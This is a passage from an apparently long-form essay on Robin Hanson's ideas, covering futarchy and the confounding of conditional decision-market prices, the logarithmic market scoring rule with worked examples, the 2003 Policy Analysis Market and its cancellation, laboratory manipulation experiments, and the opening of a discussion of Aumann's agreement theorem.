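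The traders have priced the contracts correctly, since anyone who paid 80 for the first one would lose 24 on average. But their prices are conditional estimates of what happens when the board fires the chief, and the board needs a causal estimate of what happens because it fires him. Statisticians write the first as P(A | B) and the second as P(A | do(B)), and they run randomised trials because the two differ. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner and richer, and trials suggest that taking the vitamin has little effect.

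Hanson has known about this problem from the start. He calls it decision selection bias and lists it among the problems in his 2002 slides. Others rediscovered it independently. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 essay from the rationalist community, describes a hypothetical election in which a society governed by futarchy makes the wrong choice for this reason.

In his post *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that the bias seldom leads the market to favor the wrong option. His example is also a board deciding about its chief executive, and he had to look for a worst case to get that result. But his board picks whichever option is better for the share price. The error can be very large when a board reacts to bad news instead, as the one in the table does.

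### Testing the remedies

Hanson attributes the problem to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. His remedies are meant to break this sequence, and the example of the firm shows how well each works.

| Arrangement | Price if the board fires | Price if the board keeps | Apparent effect of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 56 | 94 | −38 |
| Insider trading makes the market 95% sure of the bad state | 50.3 | 59.3 | −8.9 |
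| Insider trading makes it certain of the bad state | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| The board follows the price and adds no information | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| A lottery stops 5% of firings, with ordinary contracts | 56 | 91.7 | −35.7 |
| The same lottery, with contracts only on cases where the board wanted to fire | 56 | 46 | +10 |

The first remedy is to let people with the board's information trade. This works if their trades reveal everything they know. If some of it stays hidden, market prices can still favor the wrong decision, because a trader who is 95% sure the firm is in trouble will still treat a decision to keep the chief as a strong sign that it isn't. Directors who trade also have to give up their information for whatever the market pays, and many countries restrict such trading.

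The second is to set and announce the time of the decision, so that traders needn't fear that the board will learn something later. This alone doesn't help the firm in the table, because its board already knows the answer when trading starts. It works if the board also commits to following the price. A firing then reveals nothing new to traders, and the prices are 80 and 70.

Dynomight argues that handing over the decision is not enough, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is heads and a 41% chance that it is tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, the coin with the higher price is flipped, and bets on the other are cancelled. A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B. She wins if someone discovers that B always lands heads, and she gets her money back if someone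 discovers that it always lands tails, because B's price will collapse and A will be flipped instead. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, with an announcement about coin B a day before the close, people bid B far above A.

The announcement came before the close, so the final prices were right. Dynomight therefore added a version where, each day, there is a one-in-thirty chance that the market closes without warning and an equal chance that the organiser reveals what coin B is. In 200 such markets, about 100 close before the revelation, and B lands heads in 59 of them. In the other 100, the revelation comes first, and B is flipped only in the 59 where it always lands heads. B therefore lands heads in 118 of 159 flips and is worth about 74 cents, so the worse coin is flipped whenever the market closes early. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the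 loss can be much bigger. By the same arithmetic, a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads would trade at 62 cents, above coin A.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices and that following them naively would be a mistake. He proposes opening a new market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait, so that no information can arrive between the price and the decision. This solves the coin problem, but in a real organisation it requires every relevant fact to reach the price before a short window opens. Hanson suggests paying traders more just before the window to bring out any information they are holding back.

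A reader of Dynomight's essay partially defended ordinary decision markets with the example of a cancer patient. Suppose there is a 1% chance that tests will show that amputating a leg is the best treatment. Speculators can bid up the amputation contract at little risk, since they will almost certainly get their money back. But once the price is high enough that the surgeon might act on it, anyone who thinks amputation is a bad idea has a reason to sell. So the prices of unlikely options mean little, but the option with the highest price may still be the best. The argument is good, provided traders can see the decision coming, and the coin market that closes without warning shows why this condition matters.

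Incentives are also a problem. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's result that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by causing a worse choice. For example, a firm will pick whichever of two projects has the higher price. Project A is priced at 80, its true worth. Project B is priced at 50, but one trader knows it is worth 70. If he only corrects B's price, the firm still picks A and his bets on B are called off. If he also pushes A's price down to 65, the firm picks B. He then profits on B, and his losing bets on A are called off because the firm never carried out A.

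Changing the payouts can't fix this as long as the rejected options are never carried out. Dynomight proves a version of this. Two traders might agree on how likely the market is to approve a policy and on what will happen if it does, and disagree only about what the policy would have done in the cases where the market rejects it. Their bets are cancelled in those cases, so they expect the same winnings and bid the same amount, even though they disagree about the policy's effect.

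The remaining remedy is to make some decisions at random. In Hanson's older version, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to decide. A trader who bets on condition that this happens learns nothing about the firm from the outcome, so the prices are 80 and 70 whatever the board knows. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) gives the general result. No payment formula can guarantee honest forecasts if the organisation always takes the option with the best price, but one can if every option has some chance of being chosen, at least for traders who don't plan several moves ahead. The market has to pay more on options that are unlikely to be chosen, so an option with a 5% chance needs payouts twenty times as large.

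This remedy removes the gap completely, but it requires someone to make decisions that look wrong, and traders have little reason to research a bet that counts only once in 36 times. Under Hanson's newer, less disruptive proposal, the organisation would randomly reject 5% of the changes it was about to make, and never adopt a change at random. As the table shows, this hardly helps if the bets are conditional only on whether the chief stays, because most of the chiefs who stay are still running healthy firms. One reader of the post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the lottery. They would, and such contracts give the right answer, but only for firms whose boards already wanted a change.

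Hanson is right that the flaw is fixable, but calling it "minor" understates it. A government that opened ordinary conditional markets and compared their prices could not tell from those prices how much of the difference was causal. Despite the essay's severe title, Dynomight wants more such markets and would treat their prices like any other observational statistic.

### One number for what people want

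Even with perfect causal estimates, futarchy needs voters to settle on a single measure. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines people's values and their information, and that he wants to replace only the way it combines information, which it does badly. The economist Tyler Cowen, who also teaches at George Mason, objected in 2007 that values and beliefs do not separate so easily, and said he would bet against futarchy.

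Suppose a lower speed limit costs drivers time worth $12 billion a year and saves 100,000 years of life, or $120,000 per year of life saved. The market rejects the limit if the official measure values a year of life at $100,000 and approves it if the value is $150,000. Both sides agree on the facts, so people who want the lower limit will lobby to raise that value. This isn't necessarily worse than lobbying over the law, because the same value applies to every other policy. A car maker that gets it lowered may also weaken the hospitals its workers use.

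People also object to some policies whatever their results. Hanson's paper allows for this by letting the measure count actions that voters consider good or bad in themselves. But a legislature could then write a heavy penalty for a particular policy into the measure, and so decide the question by vote instead of by betting. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* relies on courts to strike down improper changes to the definition, and on independent agencies to do the measuring. Judges would have to tell a value from a policy preference written as one, and it is hard to see what rule they would use.

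A national measure of welfare is also poorly suited to judging most laws. It may easily distinguish rich countries from poor ones, but most laws change a country's welfare by a small fraction of one percent. A trader who sees that a law is worth 0.1% more than the market price implies can earn about that much on money tied up for years, while a recession could cost her fifty times as much. Futarchy looks better suited to a few very large questions, or to an organisation that already has one number it cares about.

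### Trials with tokens and money

Hanson hoped that companies would try decision markets. He told Open Philanthropy (2014) that with enough money he would open markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter. Cryptocurrency projects took up futarchy instead. Many of them are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, in which software controls a shared treasury and token holders decide how to use it. They can use the token's price as a measure of success without having to vote on one.

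Optimism, a network built on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, ran a trial with play money in 2025. Forecasters and the network's grants council each chose five projects from the same list of 22 for grants of 100,000 Optimism tokens. The grants were meant to increase users' deposits on Optimism and its sister networks. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025), 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The two groups had two picks in common. After 84 days, deposits had grown by about $32.5 million more at the forecasters' five projects than at the council's.

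Most of that difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of a grant. Rocket Pool, which the market had ranked first and the council second, attracted no deposits. The forecasts were also far too high, totalling about $239 million for the five winners against an actual gain of around $31 million. Play money probably contributed, since nobody lost anything by exaggerating, and supporters could bid up the forecasts for their own projects. A council member replied that the council was a poor comparison because it had received little more than a list of names.

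Optimism's follow-up, *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* (2025), tests whether the grants caused the growth and finds that the effect is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier growth. With so few projects this proves little, but the design of the market would lead one to expect it. Forecasters estimated how much each project would grow with a grant but not how much it would grow without one, so even perfect forecasts would have sent the money to projects that were about to grow anyway.

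A trial with real money had the same weakness. Geer (2025) announced in *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* that four lending services would compete for $100,000 from the Uniswap Foundation, which would go to the one with the highest forecast deposits. *Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1* (2025) names Morpho as the winner. The foundation planned a second round with two grants of $400,000 each.

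MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana network, comes closer to Hanson's design because it compares prices for both outcomes of a proposal. Each proposal gets two markets in the organisation's token, one conditional on the proposal passing and the other on it failing. According to Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy*, software carries out the proposal if the average "pass" price is at least 3% above the "fail" price. Traders have approved destroying tokens against the wishes of MetaDAO's own team. They have also approved liquidating an investment fund, mtnCapital, which returned its money to holders.

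Trading on MetaDAO proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. Six new projects raised $18.7 million through the platform, and traders approved a sale of MetaDAO's own tokens that brought in $10 million. In the first quarter of 2026, MetaDAO's revenue fell by nearly 80%, to $556,000, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* (2026). Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reports that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs by October 2026. Jito and Drift, two prominent users, also keep a platform for ordinary token voting, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*, and MetaDAO's founder admits underestimating how hard the system is to learn.

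In June 2026, a group that held about 65% of the circulating tokens of a project called Zinc proposed to buy out everyone else at 15 cents a token. Traders had approved an earlier buyout that month, but it never went ahead, partly because nothing guaranteed that the money would arrive. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026) reports $647,450 of trading over three days, more than the buyout would cost. The "pass" price closed at 16.14 cents and the "fail" price at 15.45, so the proposal passed.

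Oddly, traders paid over 16 cents for a token that holders could redeem for 15 if the deal went through. They may have expected the deal to collapse again. But a group that owns most of the tokens can also afford to lose a little on its bets to get the decision it wants, and the closing prices fit both explanations. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways for a proposer to raise the "pass" price without creating any value, and concludes that such systems still need human reviewers. MetaDAO has kept some human control. According to Blockworks, any three of a group of six key-holders can remove or cancel a proposal.

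## The market scoring rule and the Policy Analysis Market, 2001 to 2003

Decision markets need more traders than ordinary prediction markets, because every added condition multiplies the number of contracts. Two policies with two possible outcomes make four contracts, and ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Most of these combinations would never attract two people who wanted to trade. Hanson's solution was the market scoring rule, a formula that lets a computer trade with anyone at any time while limiting in advance how much the market's sponsor can lose. In the same years he worked on the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon project that would have let people bet on the future of the Middle East. It ended in July 2003, the day after two senators denounced it.

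### Markets with too few traders

Suppose only one trader knows anything about a provincial election, and the others know they are uninformed. If she offers to buy a contract at 40 cents, anyone tempted to sell should conclude that she probably knows it is worth more. So nobody sells, and the market price doesn't reflect what she knows. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this the thin market problem. It also affects people who leave an offer open for a long time, since whoever hears the news first will accept the offer once the news has made it a bad one for the person who made it. Traders therefore crowd into a few popular contracts and ignore the rest.

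Trading can also be scarce when many people turn up, because one trader's gain in a betting market is another's loss. In theory, people who care only about money and have no risk to insure against should refuse to bet with each other, even if they have private information. Real markets are much busier than this theory predicts. Hanson suggested that many traders are irrational, or that they bet to show off their expertise, as people do in bars. He doubted that new markets could attract much more of this betting without taking it from existing ones.

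Both problems go away if somebody is willing to lose money to the traders. The foundation in Hanson's neutrino story did this by making a standing offer to buy and sell. But such an offer needs a price that changes as people trade, and the foundation will want to know how much it could lose. Hanson based his solution on scoring rules, an older method of paying a single forecaster.

### Paying for an honest forecast

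Suppose an employer wants a forecaster's honest probability of rain, and promises to pay her $r$ dollars if it rains and $1-r$ dollars if it stays dry, where $r$ is the probability she reports. This payment rule rewards exaggeration. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, an honest report earns her 58 cents on average, while a report of 100% earns her 70 cents.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which she expects to earn most by reporting what she believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the quadratic rule in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic rule in 1952. If outcome $i$ happens, and the forecaster had given it probability $r_i$, they pay:

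$$\text{Quadratic: } s_i = a_i + b\left(2r_i - \sum_k r_k^2\right) \qquad \text{Logarithmic: } s_i = a_i + b\ln r_i$$

The number $a_i$ is a fixed fee, and $b$ sets the size of the stakes. The table shows what a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 70% can expect from different reports when $a_i = 0$ and $b = 1$.

| Reported chance of rain | Naive rule | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
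|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.50 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 | unlimited loss |

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $r$ expects a score of $p\ln r + (1-p)\ln(1-r)$. Its slope in $r$ is $p/r - (1-p)/(1-r)$, which is positive when $r$ is below $p$ and negative when $r$ is above $p$, so she does best by reporting $r = p$. Under the quadratic rule for a yes-or-no question, a false report costs her $2b(p-r)^2$ on average, which is zero only when $r = p$. The negative figures in the last column do not matter, because the employer can add a fixed fee large enough to make the job worth taking.

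Someone who reports 100% and is wrong loses a fixed amount under the quadratic rule, but her loss has no limit under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic payment also depends only on the probability she gave to what actually happened, not on how she divided the rest among the other outcomes. With three or more outcomes, no other proper rule has this property, which is very useful for betting on combinations.

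All this assumes that the forecaster wants to earn as much as possible on average. People who dislike risk will move their reports towards the middle. In theory the employer can correct for this by paying them in lottery tickets, but Hanson notes that practitioners usually don't consider risk aversion a big problem. Weather and economic forecasters have long used scoring rules.

Scoring rules work well for one forecaster, but the reports of several are hard to combine. Suppose two people start from a 50% chance of rain, study the evidence, and each report 70%. If they read the same weather map, the combined estimate should still be 70%. If they had independent evidence, it should be about 84% by Bayes' rule. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can give the right answer in both. A market handles this better, because each trader can look at the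 current price and decide how much she has to add.

### How the market scoring rule works

The market scoring rule lets forecasters take turns. A sponsor publishes a starting probability, and anyone can then replace the current probability with a new one. The sponsor pays the trader for the new report by the scoring rule, and the trader pays for the report it replaces by the same rule. If outcome $i$ happens, the trader who makes report number $t$ receives $s_i(r_t) - s_i(r_{t-1})$. She can't change the previous report, so she maximises her expected payment by maximising the expected value of the first term, which she does by reporting honestly.

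When the sponsor adds up the payments to all $T$ traders, every report between the starting one and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[s_i(r_t)-s_i(r_{t-1})\right]=s_i(r_T)-s_i(r_0)$$

The sponsor's cost therefore depends on the starting and final reports, not on how many people traded or what trades they made in between.

For example, take the logarithmic rule with $b = 100$ dollars and a starting probability of 50%. Ruth thinks the event is 70% likely and moves the market's probability from 50% to 70%. If the event happens, she gains $100\ln(0.7/0.5)$, or $33.65. If not, she loses $51.08, which she has to deposit when she trades. Sam thinks Ruth went too far and moves the probability back to 60%.

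| | Move | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% to 70% | +$33.65 | −$51.08 |
| Sam | 70% to 60% | −$15.42 | +$28.77 |
| Sponsor | | −$18.23 | +$22.31 |

By her own estimate, Ruth's expected gain is $8.23. It would have been $6.07 if she had stopped at 60% and $5.41 if she had gone on to 80%. The sponsor would owe a total of $18.23 for a move from 50% to 60%, whether it happened in a single trade or a thousand traders moved the price up and down along the way. The most the sponsor can lose is $69.31, which happens if the last trader is certain of the outcome and right. If the market starts with $n$ equally likely outcomes, the limit is $b\ln n$.

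Ruth's move is also an ordinary purchase of contracts. She has paid $51.08 for 84.73 contracts that each pay a dollar if the event happens. The price was 50 cents when she began to buy and 70 cents when she stopped, and she paid about 60 cents on average. Sam has in effect sold 44.18 contracts. Software usually presents the rule this way and keeps a count of the contracts it has sold. If it has sold $q_1$ "yes" and $q_2$ "no" contracts, the price of a "yes" contract is:

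$$p_1 = \frac{e^{q_1/b}}{e^{q_1/b}+e^{q_2/b}}$$

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase increases $b\ln(e^{q_1/b}+e^{q_2/b})$. She doesn't need to know anything about scoring rules or find someone to take the other side of the trade.

In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), Hanson credits the statistician Leonard Savage with showing in 1971 that a scoring rule for a single probability is equivalent to a standing offer to trade at a range of prices. Hanson extended this to many outcomes at once and let any number of people use the same rule in turn.

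The sponsor has to choose $b$ before trading starts, but the right choice depends on how much traders will spend, which the sponsor usually doesn't know. With $b = 10$, the $51.08 that Ruth spent would push the price from 50% to 99.7%, so one careless trader could make the price meaningless. With $b = 1000$, the same amount would push it to only 52.5%, but the sponsor could lose up to $693.

A sensible starting probability also saves the sponsor money. If the sponsor believes an event is 10% likely but starts the market at 50%, traders will collect a reward for moving it to 10%, and the sponsor learns nothing new. If the market starts at 10%, the sponsor could lose $230 in the unlikely case that the event happens and traders foresee it. But if 10% was a fair estimate, the average loss is at most $32.51.

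The proof that honest reporting maximizes a trader's expected payoff covers only a trader who trades once and leaves. A trader who plans to return might push the probability the wrong way, wait for others to follow her, and then profit by correcting it. Wang and Yu (2026) therefore call the incentive "myopic" in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*. Hanson replies that repeated scoring should still bring traders to a common estimate eventually, but this is a weaker guarantee than the one for a single forecaster.

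### Betting on combinations

Hanson wanted traders to be able to bet on any combination of events, and in particular on one event given another. For example, a market on rain on Monday and Tuesday might give each of the four combinations of wet and dry days a 25% chance. A trader has no opinion about Monday, but thinks that if Monday is wet, Tuesday has an 80% chance of being wet. She moves "both wet" from 25% to 40% and "wet Monday, dry Tuesday" from 25% to 10%. With $b = 100$, she gains $47.00 if both days are wet and loses $91.63 if only Monday is wet. She gains and loses nothing if Monday is dry, so her bet on Tuesday is conditional on rain on Monday.

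The market's chance of rain on Monday is still 50%, as it should be, because she risked nothing on whether it would rain that day and may know nothing about it. The logarithmic rule ensures this because her payment in each case depends only on that case's old and new probabilities. For her to receive nothing when Monday is dry, the probabilities of the dry-Monday cases must not change.

The quadratic rule doesn't allow this, because its payment in each case includes the squares of all the probabilities. Making the two wet-Monday cases less equal raises the sum of those squares and reduces her payment on a dry Monday. To bring that payment back to zero, the market has to give a dry Monday a higher probability. The same bet would lower the chance of rain on Monday from 50% to about 46%, for no reason connected with Monday's weather. Hanson proved that when there are at least three cases, every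 rule except the logarithmic one sometimes does this.

The logarithmic rule also preserves many judgments that two events are unrelated. Suppose market prices imply that rain on Wednesday is independent of rain on Monday once it is known whether it rained on Tuesday. They will still imply this after someone bets on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday. Hanson thought this mattered because people are bad at stating probabilities but quite good at saying which things affect which. A specialist on Syria could trade on how one Syrian event depends on another without changing someone else's estimate for Turkey.

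Letting traders bet on combinations of events costs the sponsor no more than running a separate market on each event. With ten separate markets on yes-or-no questions, each with $b = 100$ and starting at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most 10 × $69.31, or $693. With one market on all 1,024 combinations, the sponsor can lose at most $100\ln 1024$, which is also $693. If the sponsor starts with some idea of how the events are related, the expected maximum loss is lower than for separate markets. Traders as a group therefore can't earn more either. The sponsor adds no money for combinations, so someone who studies how two events are connected is paid from the same pot as the people who study each event alone.

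The computer's work does increase with the number of questions. With a dozen or so, it can store the probability of every combination of answers and calculate exactly. Thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion combinations, which was too many for the computers of 2003. A Bayesian network can reduce the storage by recording only which events directly influence which, and the computer calculates the rest when a trader asks. But exact calculation in such a network can also take impossibly long, because it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a generally fast method.

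Approximate prices are risky for the sponsor, who has promised to trade at them. A trader who notices that the software tends to overprice a certain kind of combination can sell it, buy the same thing through a series of simpler bets, and keep the difference. He can repeat this for as long as the error lasts. Hanson suggested running several market makers, each covering a group of questions small enough for prices to be calculated exactly. Traders could profit from any differences between their prices, but each market maker would have a fixed maximum loss, so the total loss would also be capped.

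### The Policy Analysis Market

The Pentagon's interest began with Michael Foster, who ran the quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation. In 2000 he persuaded DARPA to fund research on prediction markets. Hanson, in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, sums up DARPA's first call for proposals as a request to show that markets that worked elsewhere would work on defence problems. One of the two winners was Net Exchange, a company that John Ledyard founded and whose subcontractors included Hanson, his former assistant at Caltech, and David Porter. The initial grant was $100,000 for six months, with $750,000 to follow over two years.

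The team wanted to forecast instability around the world and how American policy would affect it. It settled for eight countries because the Economist Intelligence Unit, which would judge the outcomes, charged a high price for each one. The project's website, as quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, listed Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement. Other markets would cover subjects such as world trade, American military casualties and Western deaths from terrorism, bringing the total to about a hundred.

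The combinations were the main attraction. A trader could bet on how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, what that would do to neighbouring countries, and how all of this would change the price of oil. Net Exchange had years of experience with markets where companies trade packages of goods, and first adapted one of these. A dozen students traded on it for a few days with real money, and made only about a dozen trades. Hanson calls this "a serious failure". One would expect this result from the thin market problem, since a student who wants to bet on a particular combination has to find others whose offers fit it.

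The team then compared several methods in the laboratory. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) describes two set-ups in which each person had different information about a set of yes-or-no variables, a few of which were related. One had three people and three variables. The other had six people and eight variables, which makes 256 combinations and 255 independent prices, since the last price follows from the rest. The experimenters tested ordinary markets with a separate contract for each variable, a combinatorial market that collected offers and matched them all at once, and a combinatorial market maker. They also had people report alone to a scoring rule, and tested two ways of merging those reports.

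Six people had five minutes to set 255 prices, and the market maker gave the most accurate results. They could not have set that many prices one at a time, but each trade with a market maker also changes the probabilities of related combinations, so a few well-chosen trades are enough. This was good evidence for the method, but the test had only eight variables. A hundred yes-or-no questions would have about $10^{30}$ combinations, and the team spent most of its second grant on a version that could handle a larger market.

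The public market was to have a $50,000 subsidy, so Hanson's team limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. A hundred testers would start on 1 September 2003 with $100 each, and the public would join on 1 January 2004. Reason magazine reported a much bigger plan, with 10,000 traders by October and a cost of $8 million. According to Hanson, Foster had requested the $8 million for his whole research programme over several years and hadn't received it.

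### Cancelled in a day

By the summer of 2003 the project was already in danger. In 2002 DARPA had put it in an office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral known for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal. Another of the office's projects, Total Information Awareness, proposed to search databases for signs of terrorism, and the Senate had voted to cut off the whole office's funding over privacy concerns. In May DARPA had told Congress about its research on prediction markets, using a biological attack on Israel as its example.

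Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, then designed a website with a sample trading screen faintly visible in the background. He had filled in some colourful examples, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. According to *The Policy Analysis Market* (Hanson, 2007), these examples took up less than 2% of the screens. The site also invited visitors to suggest their own topics, which *Best Guess* (Klarreich, 2003), a Science News article, describes as a public-relations blunder.

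On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan told reporters that the Pentagon was about to let people bet on terrorist attacks. Wyden called it a "federal betting parlor on atrocities". The secretary of defense announced the cancellation the next morning. Hanson says that nobody from Congress had asked the team by then whether the accusation was true or whether it could drop the offending parts, and that DARPA said nothing in the team's defence. Poindexter resigned within weeks, and Congress ended the rest of his office's research that autumn.

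The senators were wrong about the main plan, which concerned quarterly statistics for whole countries. But the plan did include a market on total deaths from terrorism, and the team's own website had given an assassination as an example, so the senators had not invented the idea of betting on violence. Their practical fear was that terrorists would profit from their own attacks. Bets were to be limited to a few tens of dollars, so any profit would have been very small. The fear makes more sense for a market with high stakes, and a milder version of it has returned in worries about insider trading on today's exchanges.

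Hanson later defended the bolder idea of markets on specific features of terrorist attacks, according to *Terrorism Futures* (Peter 2005), a post on an investor's blog. The blogger calls this defending the straw man that the critics had attacked. Hanson claimed only that such markets might have some value, though less than markets on how a change in the security budget would affect the harm from terrorism.

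Some sceptics thought the market would have failed anyway. Daniel (2003), in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, observed that a website supposedly months from live trading consisted of five static pages. A reader who used betting exchanges made the same complaint in 2005, in the comments on a post by the economics site Econlib (2005). He listed the details he would expect to see, including who guaranteed the bets, how winnings would be taxed, which states' residents could join, and what happened in a dispute. Hanson answered that the team had tested prototype software in the laboratory, had made a lot of progress on many of these issues, and was a month from letting in its first hundred users. His answer is convincing for the September test, where the testers would have played with money from the project, but less convincing for the public launch four months later, which would have faced American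 gambling law.

Hanson also studied the press coverage, in *The informed press favored the Policy Analysis Market* (Hanson, 2005). He had independent raters score 396 articles from 1 to 7 on how favourable they were to the project, then compared the scores with six signs that a journalist was well informed. Articles tended to be more favourable if they mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, appeared later, were longer, reported news instead of opinion, or ran in publications that were more prestigious or came out less often. Hanson concluded that people who knew more about the market liked it more, and that the government had sided with those who knew less.

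The pattern is striking, but the signs of knowledge also reflect other things. The people still writing about prediction markets after the scandal were presumably those who found them interesting. An Econlib reader proposed a less flattering explanation, that it takes time to think of a rationale for a bad idea. Mentioning first-hand sources is the most direct evidence of knowledge, but most people with first-hand knowledge of this market were building it.

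### Experiments on manipulation

The team had worried about a different kind of abuse from the beginning. A foreign government, or an official with a favourite policy, might trade at a loss to make the prices support it. Suppose the market scoring rule is set with $b = 100$, the true chance of a coup is 50%, and somebody pushes the price to 70% to cause alarm. He loses $8.72 on average, and anyone who pushes it back to 50% gains $8.72 on average. A manipulator therefore pays other people to correct him, but this works only if they can recognise the error and stake enough to reverse it. The planned limit on bets would have restrained both the manipulator and his opponents.

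Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in a laboratory market and published the results in 2006. They gave some of the traders an extra reward for higher prices. Those traders made higher offers, but the others changed the prices they would accept, and the manipulators did not make the market less accurate. However, *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, a later study of laboratory markets, lists this experiment among several where prices were substantially wrong. If the prices were already poor, the manipulators' failure to make them worse is less reassuring.

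A later experiment, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave manipulators plenty of money and no reason to care about trading losses. They destroyed the information in the prices and misled people who used the market to make forecasts. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the manipulators in that experiment still had their own trading profits to think about, which a government trying to influence a war would not. Manipulation is therefore least worrying where many informed people can bet large sums, and most worrying in the small, subsidised markets that the scoring rule makes possible.

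### What became of the rule

Companies adopted the logarithmic rule quickly, mostly for play money or small prizes. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) records that Microsoft Research used the rule in an internal exchange from 2003 to 2006. Microsoft's markets covered topics such as product schedules and bug counts. Several firms sold software based on the rule. CNN used one such product for its play-money markets on the 2008 American election, where more than 55,000 people made close to three million trades in nine months. The rule later set the prices in the replication markets for psychology and economics. *A Bayesian Market Maker*, by Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues, describes variants of the rule as the standard for prediction markets.

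They also point out that the rule generally loses money and so needs a subsidy. That is the purpose of the rule for a sponsor who wants information, but a serious drawback for a company that wants to profit from trading. Other researchers tried to solve the problem of choosing $b$ by letting it grow as more money arrives. Brahma and colleagues object that these versions react too slowly when traders suddenly change their minds, for example after important news, and propose a market maker that estimates the true value from incoming trades.

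The largest exchanges have mostly returned to the older method, the order book, which is a public list of offers to buy and sell that a computer matches. Wang and Yu list Polymarket, the world's biggest exchange by volume, as an order book. Drift and Limitless, two smaller exchanges that also run on cryptocurrency networks, use order books too. Kalshi, the leader in the United States, is a centralised exchange regulated by the federal government. According to Gensyn's *LMSR (Logarithmic Market Scoring Rule)*, the commercial reason for using an order book is that it leaves the risk of losing money with the traders instead of the exchange.

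An order book works well for a presidential election, because there are always people willing to take either side. It is much less useful to a lone expert on a provincial election, who has to wait for somebody willing to trade with her. Popular questions never needed Hanson's rule, and most of the questions he designed it for, such as how a troop withdrawal would affect a neighbouring country's stability, would attract too little trading for an exchange to justify the subsidy the rule requires.

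The rule still has some commercial use. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) describes a market where people bet on which AI model will win a competition. Each contract pays one token if its model wins, and the logarithmic rule sets the prices. Members of the public, rather than a sponsor who wants to know the answer, deposit the money that covers the market maker's losses, up to a limit set by $b$. They receive the trading fees in return, and profit only if the fees exceed what they lose to better-informed traders.

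## Why honest people should not agree to disagree, 2001 to 2006

Traders should be wary of anyone eager to bet against them, because that person probably knows something they don't. The same reasoning applies to sincere disagreement when no money is at stake. Between 2001 and 2006, Hanson concluded from this that people who cared only about the truth would hardly ever keep disagreeing once they knew each other's opinions. Since people constantly do, he and a colleague argued that most disagreement is dishonest. This conclusion is awkward for Hanson because his prediction markets need people to disagree, and Yudkowsky never accepted the practical advice that seems to follow from it.

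### John, Mary and the car

The theory starts with a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Aumann considered two Bayesians with the same prior, meaning that they would believe the same things if they had the same information. He proved that if their estimates of something are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

Two people can both know a fact without it being common knowledge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates this with an old puzzle about muddy children in his talk *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). In a version with two children, both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. An adult announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if she is muddy herself. Each child already knew that at least one was muddy, because she could see the other, but she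 did not know that the other child knew it. After the announcement, each can reason that the other would answer at once if she saw a clean forehead. When neither answers, both realise that they are muddy.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains Aumann's theorem with a story. John and Mary hear a noise, look out of different windows, and see the same car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. They keep exchanging and revising their estimates of the car's age until neither estimate changes. Suppose John ends at five years and Mary at three, and this is common knowledge.

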